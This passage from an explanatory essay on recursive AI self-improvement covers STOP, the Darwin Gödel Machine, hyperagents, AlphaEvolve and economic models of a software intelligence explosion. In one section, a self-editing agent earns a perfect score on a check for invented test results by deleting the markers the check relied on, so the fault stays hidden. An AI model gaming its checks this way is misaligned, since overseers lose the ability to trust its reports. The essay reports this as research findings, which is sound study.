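GPT-3.5 often produced reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. In one case, its new improver had a small chance of randomly changing each line of code. This did little damage to a short solution but broke the improver itself, which was longer. Lenat had run into a similar problem with EURISKO's long heuristics.

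These results are evidence for a threshold. The loop and the starting program were the same, but the stronger model made the improver better and the weaker ones made it worse. GPT-3.5 started with the higher accuracy, so its problem was writing improvers, not solving the original task. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from three models, one test problem and only five runs with GPT-4. It cannot show where the threshold lies or how sharp it is.

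Zelikman and colleagues tested one of GPT-4's best improvers on five new tasks without changing it further, and it beat the first improver on all of them. It scored 75 per cent on a standard logic puzzle, compared with the first improver's 21, but gained less than two points on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

The scores needed checking. In an early version of the experiment, one program got an accuracy of over 1,000 per cent because it returned its answers in an unexpected format. The team stresses that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

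### An archive of agents

STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad round can spoil the rounds that follow. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept a growing archive of agents instead. Their system starts with one coding agent, built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them. Each round goes as follows:

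1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and tries more tasks, up to 200 for the best agents. Otherwise the system discards it.

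A child can join the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. The system picks parents at random, but high scores and few children improve an agent's chances. If an agent solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + *n*).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30 per cent but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the second agent. This gives unpromising agents a chance to produce better descendants. The ancestors of the best agent on one benchmark included two that did worse than their parents.

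### What the archive and the self-editing were worth

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix reported faults in real Python software, and Polyglot sets programming exercises in several languages. Each run produced 80 new agents. The team also ran versions of the system with one feature missing:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
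| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These scores come from samples of each benchmark. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the first agent scored 14.2 per cent and the best one 30.7, so the gain was real but smaller than on the sample. The system had used that sample to choose its best agents, which tends to favour agents that were lucky on those tasks.

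Without the archive, there was almost no progress. One bad edit could damage the only agent left, which then had to repair itself.

The version in which the first agent makes every edit is the most informative about recursion. The agents in its archive could get better at programming, but the agent editing them stayed the same. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system, so most of the progress did not require better editors. The remaining 11 and 10 points roughly measure what self-editing added. On SWE-bench, 51 per cent of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the first agent made every edit, which also suggests that later editors were better.

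A full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Runs without self-editing or without the archive cost about $10,000 each, so the gap in results might have been smaller at equal cost. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, which suggests that most of the money went on testing whether changes had worked. A Gödel machine would instead spend its time looking for proofs that a change would help.

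### The model stayed the same

All of these gains came from changes to the scaffold. The system never changed the language models' weights or tried to train a new model. Its best agents could view part of a file and replace a few lines without rewriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best one.

Some of the changes worked well with other models. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best SWE-bench agent, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent in the first agent. They say the Polyglot agent's improvements carried over too, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The improvements raised its Polyglot score from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its larger gains came with o3-mini, the model used during the search.

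The system's closure was low because people supplied the models, the tasks, the tests and the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues left that rule fixed partly because letting the agents change it could have required far more compute. They write that the agents could in principle rewrite the code for training a model, but left this for future work. Other researchers have since tested agents that train models.

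### A perfect score for the wrong reason

In a separate run, the team used the system to deal with a fault in the agents. When a task's record grew very long, Claude sometimes wrote out results for tests it had never run. The team scored each new agent on avoiding this, with a maximum of 2.

One agent scored 1.67 by making real progress on the fault. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two rounds of changes, but it had been told to leave certain markers in its records alone and had removed them. The check needed those markers to detect invented results, so it no longer found the fault, which was still there.

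The team had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-editing, and found that tricks like this were more common when the code was visible. Hiding the code therefore helps but does not solve the problem. People noticed the trick by reading the changes, which is feasible for a few agents working on one small fault but would be much harder for thousands of changes to a large system.

### Do the successors get better at improving?

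Later systems have changed different parts of the loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes one called Live-SWE-Agent, which makes new tools for itself while it works on a software problem. Its results show better performance on the task, but they give little evidence of whether it has become better at improving itself.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine of 2025 judges an agent by how well its descendants do. This measure is closer to what matters for recursion, because an agent that is mediocre at programming may still have excellent descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a program that knew exactly how well an agent's descendants would do could imitate a Gödel machine. Real programs don't know this, so they have to estimate an agent's potential from the descendants they have seen.

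*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of the ability to improve. The original Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing its own code. That is reasonable when the task is programming, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its code. A hyperagent combines an agent that does the task with an editor that changes both the agent and itself.

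The team let hyperagents work on two tasks in the same run. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write the reward formulas used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median scores from five runs on tasks that the agents had not practised:

| System | Predicting acceptance | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
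| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine that people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed editor | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents did much better than the original system, but their lead over the version that people had adapted was too small to be statistically reliable. They had roughly matched human engineers' work on the editor. On the first task, the first agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the early gain came from learning to do that.

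To measure the editor separately, Zhang and colleagues stopped it from changing itself and let it make up to 50 new agents for the unfamiliar task of grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They recorded how much the best new agent improved on the starting agent. The original editor's median gain was zero. Editors from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine did no better, even though they had produced good agents for the earlier tasks. Editors from the hyperagent runs produced large gains, and after a further test the researchers attributed nearly all of the benefit to the editor rather than to the agent that came with it.

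At least in this experiment, the system also got better at making improvements. Useful changes to the editor included adding a lasting memory and a record of how earlier agents had performed. Some of the gain may have a simple explanation. The first agent for the mathematics task also scored zero because it used the wrong format, so an editor that had learned to look for such errors could easily improve on it.

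The experiment does not show that the feedback grows. To show this, researchers would have to measure successive editors in the same way and find that the gains from one to the next were not shrinking. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Their language models and tests were also fixed, as was the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

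Jeff Clune worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reports that Clune put the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five. Clune has a financial interest in such systems because he is a founder of Recursive Superintelligence, which raised more than $650 million to build them.

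Zitong Yang, who completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford in 2026, told Schlak that people still have to decide which code an AI should improve. He thinks the main gap is verification, because a system that cannot check whether its new version is better may get stuck after one round. The Darwin Gödel Machine could run for 80 rounds because people had already written tests for every programming task.

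## AlphaEvolve and the chips it runs on

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the code around a language model but did not change the model itself. In May 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaEvolve, a system whose results have had a small effect on the model it uses. AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models to search for better algorithms, and Google has used some of the results to train Gemini faster and to design the chips that Gemini runs on.

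### How AlphaEvolve searches

Before a search starts, an engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the system's white paper, describe a loop that then runs without people:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database to improve, with some other earlier programs as inspiration.
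2. It puts these programs, their scores and the engineer's instructions into a prompt.
3. A Gemini model replies with changes to particular lines of code. At first Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, supplied many ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied an occasional better one.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the changes and runs the evaluator. Easy tests come first, so bad programs drop out cheaply.
5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, the database keeps a variety of programs, not only the best ones.

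The evaluator can spend about 100 hours of computing on a single program. But it has to grade the result automatically, so AlphaEvolve cannot work on problems that need experiments done by hand. Writing a good evaluator can also take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve in mathematics, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

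DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, changed at most 20 lines of code, needed millions of suggestions from its language model and gained nothing from a larger model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of suggestions and does better with better models. This last difference matters most for recursion, because improving Gemini should also improve AlphaEvolve's search.

### A faster kernel and a simpler circuit

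Training a model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, called matrices. A kernel is a small, heavily used piece of code that does one such operation on a chip. The kernel has to cut the matrices into blocks, and the best block size depends on the chip. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing blocks using only measured running times, without any details of the hardware.

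Google DeepMind's public announcement of *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the new rule made an important Gemini kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The search took days instead of the weeks experts would have needed.

If the kernel's speed rose by 23 per cent, its running time fell by about 19 per cent. For that to save 1 per cent of all training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5 per cent of it. Cutting the kernel's remaining running time to zero would therefore save only about another 4 per cent, and gains beyond that would have to come from other parts of the training code.

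AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule had been in use for over a year by May 2025 and recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. In chip design, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices. Google planned to use the simpler circuit in a coming version of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the chip it designs for AI.

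AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method of that kind. This result is separate from the savings described above. The faster kernel does ordinary multiplication in better-sized blocks.

### What a 1 per cent saving does to the next round

Suppose that a training run takes 100 days and that each new model helps make the next run shorter. If the first gain is 1 per cent, the next run takes 99 days and the model after it arrives one day sooner. The longer-term effect depends on later gains:

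| Rounds of improvement | Training run if every gain is 1% (days) | Training run if each gain is half the last (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 2 | 98.0 | 98.5 |
| 3 | 97.0 | 98.3 |
| 10 | 90.4 | 98.0 |
| 69 | 50.0 | 98.0 |

If the gains shrink, the run never gets much shorter than 98 days. If they stay constant, the run takes half as long after 69 rounds, but those rounds take nearly 14 years in total, compared with about 19 years without any gains.

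Constant gains do eventually lead to an explosion on paper. The total time for all future runs is

100 + 99 + 98.01 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 10,000 days,

so an infinite number of rounds would fit into about 27 years. But this works only if training is the whole of each generation. If choosing data, running experiments and testing for safety take another 200 days, the first gain shortens a generation from 300 days to 299. Later generations can never take less than 200 days, however fast training becomes.

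As with the compilers that only got faster, a shorter training run doesn't by itself make the next model better at research. Google could use the saving to train a slightly better model in the same 100 days, and AlphaEvolve might then find slightly better improvements. Testing whether this feedback grows would require results from several generations of Gemini on the same search problems. Google has published only one figure for training time, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, doesn't add another.

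### Google's claims since then

The update shows that Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve, including to design its next TPUs. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache (a small, fast store of data), while similar work had previously taken people months. The update lists successes but not how many searches failed.

Google now also sells AlphaEvolve. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a limited release to cloud customers, and general release followed in July 2026. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its large models, according to Google DeepMind. This gain is much bigger than Gemini's, probably in part because Google's engineers had already spent years tuning their training code.

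In October 2026 Google released a new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon. Its agents had already freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory across the company's data centres, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Comparing this with the 0.7 per cent from AlphaEvolve would require knowing Google's total memory.

Google's leaders described its progress on RSI differently, but their statements are compatible because one concerned the start of the process and the other the end. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and the model working together on the next version. In Kantrowitz's *Sundar Pichai*, an interview from the same month, Google's chief executive said the company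 was still "pretty far from the end state of RSI". He described loops in various parts of model development, with agents and researchers working side by side.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. The Russian technology site iXBT gives some of the report's evidence in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026):

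- AI wrote more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code.
- The share of code changes that staff handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September.
- Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal test.
- An index of Gemini's performance on 92 tests grew by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before.

The index grew about 30 per cent faster after April, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and compute. The finding also relied on a survey of only 12 senior managers and specialists, so it is weak evidence that there was no acceleration, though better evidence that Google had not been able to measure one.

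Google has since made stronger claims. On its third-quarter earnings call, it told investors to expect rapid improvement because of recursive self-improvement, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*. Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Pichai also said teams using Argon had shipped 35 per cent more code with 30 per cent fewer errors. But those teams worked on Chrome, advertising and search, and writing more code for those products doesn't make the next Gemini better.

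On 30 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of DeepMind in August, went further and claimed that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The situation may have changed since the Argon report, because Google had released three more models by then. But supporting his claim would require a measurement that separates AI's contribution from that of extra compute, and Google does not appear to have published one. In July Pichai had told investors that the next frontier models would need "much larger base models" (The Decoder, *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"*). Larger models would probably perform better even if AI had done none of the research.

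### Three loops of different lengths

AlphaEvolve's kernel and its circuit belong to different loops. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought separate three possibilities by what AI systems are able to improve:

| Type | What AI improves | Closest example from AlphaEvolve | When the next generation benefits |
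|---|---|---|---|
| Software | algorithms, training methods and data | the Gemini kernel | at the next training run |
| AI technology | software and chip design | the TPU circuit | after a factory makes the new chips |
| Full stack | software, chip design and chip production | faster simulations for a chip-making company | after someone builds new equipment or factories |

The software loop is the fastest because it can use chips that already exist, but those chips limit how many experiments researchers can run. The other two loops can raise that limit, so feedback could continue even after software improvements alone had started to run out. A full-stack loop would have to include power stations, mines and the robots or people who build them.

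The hardware loop is slow. According to Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, Pichai said that Google's compute in 2026 reflected decisions he made in 2024, and that everyone in the industry wished they had planned for twice as much. In May 2025, AlphaEvolve's circuit was due to go into an "upcoming" TPU. A year later, Google DeepMind still described what appears to be the same circuit as part of its next generation of chips.

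A long delay doesn't necessarily make the hardware loop less important. Suppose a company trains a new model every six months and gets new chips every two years. If AI makes each generation of chips 10 per cent better, that is equivalent to a gain of about 2.4 per cent per model, which is more than AlphaEvolve saved in training time.

### AI in chip design

Chip designers describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog. Software turns the description into logic gates, then engineers and their tools decide where to place the gates and how to connect them. Engineers test the design thoroughly before sending it to a factory, because a mistake in a finished chip is very expensive to fix.

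AlphaEvolve works on the Verilog stage. Any change it makes must pass checks that the new circuit does the same job as the old one. These checks are much more reliable than a benchmark score, but they don't test whether the designers chose the right job for the circuit.

Other researchers have had mixed results with a similar method. *EvolVE* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to generate and improve Verilog. The system made a matrix-multiplication circuit 12 per cent quicker without making it larger. On a circuit for recognising patterns in images, its version was within 1 per cent of the engineers' original design, which was probably close to the best the system could find.

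The longest dispute is about the next stage, placement. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*. Their program, later named AlphaChip, learned by trial and error to arrange the large blocks of a chip. They reported that in less than six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human engineers. Google has used it to help lay out several generations of TPU.

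Critics doubted that AlphaChip was better than existing methods. In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published an attempt to reproduce its results. In most of their comparisons, it did worse than simulated annealing, a much older method that tries random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who had worked at Google, argued that the original paper left out details needed to check its claims.

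Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had not trained the program on other chips first and had given it far less compute. This is a serious objection, because AlphaChip is supposed to improve with experience. *Nature* looked into the complaints and kept the paper, with an addendum.

Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts work in real chips. It is much weaker evidence that they beat the best alternatives, because outsiders cannot see what other tools would have produced for the same TPU designs. A fair test would run each method on the same modern chips with the same compute, after pre-training AlphaChip.

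### What Google still has to buy

Even if AI designed a whole TPU, Google would still need outside manufacturers to make it. It relies mainly on TSMC in Taiwan, which buys its most advanced chip-printing machines from the Dutch company ASML. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the fast memory that sits beside AI chips. Data centres also need electricity, and new power stations and grid connections can take years to build.

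These supplies limit the loop, just as imported parts limited the lunar factory. A better design gets more computing out of each chip but doesn't produce more chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, can pay suppliers to expand, and Mathur reports that the company expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. People still have to decide to spend that money and build the factories.

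AI has also begun to help with chip manufacturing. Substrate, a company developing chip-making technology, used AlphaEvolve to run several times faster simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. With faster simulations, engineers can try more ideas on a computer, but they still have to test the good ones in a real machine.

IEEE Spectrum's *AI Is Starting to Build Better AI* (2026) describes RSI as emerging, with people still in the loop. In a chip factory, those people include engineers who have learned from years of practice which small change in temperature or chemistry might be ruining a batch. Much of this knowledge is hard to write down and never reaches a manual or a training set. An AI system could learn some of it from the factory's sensors, if the manufacturer shared the data. But an advanced chip can take three months or more to make. If each trial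 depended on the result of the last, ten trials would take at least two and a half years, however quickly the AI system analysed the results.

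## When a self-improvement loop would sustain itself

New chips take years to design and manufacture, so an intelligence explosion within months would have to come mainly from software. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips, and the AI systems running on them do all the company's research into better AI software. Each improvement lets the same chips do more research. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Progress speeds up or slows to a stop depending on which effect is stronger.

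### The simplest model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with an imaginary company that starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

If the second doubling takes 6 papers, the two researchers need 3 months. If the third takes 18, the four researchers need 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce grows. If the second doubling instead takes only 3 papers and the third takes 4.5, the researchers need 1.5 months and then a little over 1 month. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

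The return to research effort, *r*, puts this in one number. It is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Let *E* be efficiency and *W* the total research, both starting at 1. Then

*E* = *W*^*r*, so *W* = *E*^(1/*r*).

Each time efficiency doubles, *W* grows by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), and the extra research needed for the next doubling grows by the same factor. The AI systems also do twice as much research a month as before. So

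time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2.

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is above 1, each takes less time than the last, and if *r* is below 1, each takes more. The table starts with a doubling that takes 60 days:

| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needed, compared with the last doubling | 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
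| First doubling (days) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Second | 120 | 60 | 42 |
| Third | 240 | 60 | 30 |
| Fourth | 480 | 60 | 21 |
| Fifth | 960 | 60 | 15 |
| Sixth | 1,920 | 60 | 11 |
| Total for a 64-fold improvement | 3,780 | 360 | 179 |

When *r* is 2, the total never goes above 205 days, so efficiency would become infinite within seven months. That cannot happen, because there is a limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. As software approaches that limit, *r* has to fall towards zero. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the limit to be only slightly above the level of the first AI systems that can do all the research. A value above 1 therefore means that progress speeds up for a while, but nobody knows for how long.

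### Why faster progress may not sustain itself

Suppose *r* is 0.5 and AI triples a company's research effort overnight. The next doubling takes 20 days instead of 60, but the following ones take 40, 80 and 160 days, so progress is soon slower than it was before the increase.

A loop that is slowing down can still improve software a lot. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, Forethought calculates that software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. It compares this very roughly with the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems, which comes from more chips as well as better software.

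Rapid progress can also come from outside the loop. Each year, leading AI companies have been doubling or tripling their staff, and the world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold. Progress that depends on this growth would slow if the growth stopped.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, under which an acceleration is self-sustaining if AI could keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Replacing every human researcher would not be enough to pass this test, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could still grow faster than the AI researchers improved, a possibility Good's argument leaves out.

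### Is *r* above 1?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results in several industries. The chip industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Across the American economy, progress per researcher halved about every 13 years.

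Research productivity can fall even when *r* is above 1, although people often cite these results as evidence against an intelligence explosion. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, which puts *r* at around 5. For the American economy as a whole, the same kind of calculation gives an *r* of about a third. So *r* depends heavily on the field, and AI software might be closer to chips than to the whole economy.

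Forethought collected estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Each one compares how fast efficiency improved in a field with how fast its research effort grew:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a mathematical planning method | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
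| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |

The image recognition estimate ranges widely, from 0.8 to 2.4. It also measures training efficiency, while the simplest model is about how many AI researchers the chips can run.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted *r* upwards, because they thought that better scaffolds and later training could as much as double it, and that new abilities, which efficiency figures don't measure, could double it again. That gave a range of about 1 to 4. They cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the historical progress took place while the supply of compute was growing. This final range leaves open whether the loop would sustain itself. The adjustments rest largely on judgement, and they are large enough to change the answer.

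Ho and Whitfill (2025) similarly argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that earlier estimates suggest a substantial chance that *r* is above 1, but that the data are weak and the models may leave out important factors. They recommend targeted experiments instead of further arguments about the same figures.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that such an explosion has about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. Both figures assume that AI systems have already taken over all the research.

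### Can research labour replace compute?

Software research needs experiments as well as researchers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went on final training runs and nearly all the rest went on experiments.

If ten times as many researchers have to share the same chips, progress depends on how far their extra work can make up for the lack of extra chips. At one extreme, every useful idea needs its own large experiment, so the extra researchers spend their time waiting for chips. At the other, they can choose experiments more carefully, find errors before starting and stop failing runs early, so ten times the labour might produce several times the progress.

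In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of researchers and compute changed as the relative cost of the two changed. In their first calculation, labour could replace compute fairly easily, which would allow an intelligence explosion even with a fixed supply of chips. When they accounted for how much more expensive it had become to test an idea at the scale of the best models, labour and compute were complements, so a shortage of one could limit what the other could contribute.

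The two calculations differ on what counts as a useful experiment. If results from small models carry over to large ones, researchers can test ideas with little compute. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But some improvements work much better in large models. Work cited by Cunningham and colleagues estimates the yearly gain in pretraining efficiency at about 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. A company with a fixed supply of chips might not get the larger gains.

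It is also possible that researchers found improvements for large models because companies wanted them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if compute were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for ways to use small training runs well. They suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

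The time needed to train each new model is another obstacle. Forethought thinks this would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it, because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, a company with a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model.

### A loop drawn as arrows

Cunningham and colleagues include these obstacles in a larger model of AI development, drawn as a diagram with an arrow from each input to whatever it helps to produce. Each arrow has a strength, which economists call an elasticity. It is the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1 per cent and everything else stays the same.

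The basic diagram has two loops that start with the efficiency of today's algorithms. In the short loop, existing algorithms affect the search for new ones, usually by leaving fewer easy improvements to find. The longer loop is the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. A loop's strength is the product of the values on its arrows, and the acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1.

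With made-up numbers, suppose the short loop has a strength of 0.4. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up the discovery of improvements by 0.5 per cent. The total is

0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8,

so progress slows down. If AI gets better at research and the last figure rises to 0.9, the total becomes 1.12 and progress speeds up. The threshold is 1 because efficiency and the monthly improvement then grow by the same percentage, which keeps the growth rate constant.

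Because the arrows are multiplied, one bottleneck can stop the loop. If a lack of data, experiments or human judgement reduces any arrow to zero, the product is zero. A loop can also pass the threshold for a time and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. For example, suppose training needs two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, training would still need half as much as before.

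The model also separates narrow capability, which AI needs to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which makes it useful in the wider economy. The loop requires only narrow capability, so AI could get rapidly better at programming, mathematics and other tasks with quick, reliable tests while improving slowly at messier work. Such an acceleration might do little for economic growth. But narrow progress might spread to other kinds of work, for example if AI discovered a way for models to learn new subjects from much less data.

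Better models also earn more money, which pays for more chips and data to make the next models better. This loop could push the total above 1 even if software alone fell short, but improvement would then be only as fast as investment and construction allow.

### Not strong enough yet, on loose figures

To estimate whether AI had reached the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues rewrote the condition as three numbers that have to multiply to more than 1:

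1. **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, which gives a value of 1. This is the *r* of the simplest model.
2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds around 6.5 points. The value is therefore 6.5.
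3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is the increase in research effort from one more ECI point. It is the least certain of the three.

The third number has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent a point. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which is 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. More recently, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, below the 15 per cent needed.

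At 9 per cent, the three numbers multiply to about 0.6. Doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about half, but the next doubling would need twice as much research, so it would take about a third longer.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, because staff estimated it themselves and engineering tasks are only part of research. If AI had only doubled productivity, the result would be about 4 per cent a point. This appears to support the conclusion, but changing other assumptions could easily reverse it.

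The 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, so the recent effect could be larger. If the first 8 points had brought no benefit and the last 8 had brought all of it, each recent point would be worth about 19 per cent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The first number could be wrong too. They list another estimate that the efficiency of the whole development process grew tenfold a year, not threefold. Using it would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew much faster as a result,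 the return to research would be lower and the threshold higher.

Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The companies could make the estimate much better by publishing data that is not yet public, such as the share of research spending that goes on running AI models to do research.

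### Delay and a hardening frontier

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the time that an improvement takes to go round the loop. His model has a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease, which depends on three quantities:

*R* = *χ* × *a* ÷ *σ*.

Here *a* is how much a gain in capability could raise research productivity. The share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next model is *χ*. Frontier hardness, *σ*, is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. (Burtsev calls *χ* "operational closure", but it measures something different from the closure of a factory or printer.)

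Suppose a gain in capability could make research 10 per cent more productive, but only 60 per cent of that benefit reaches the next model. Suppose also that the same gain makes further progress 8 per cent harder. Then *R* is 0.6 × 10 ÷ 8 = 0.75, and the effect of the gain fades with each round. If better testing and engineering raised that share to 90 per cent, with no change in the AI's own research ability, *R* would be about 1.13, and small gains would grow from one round to the next.

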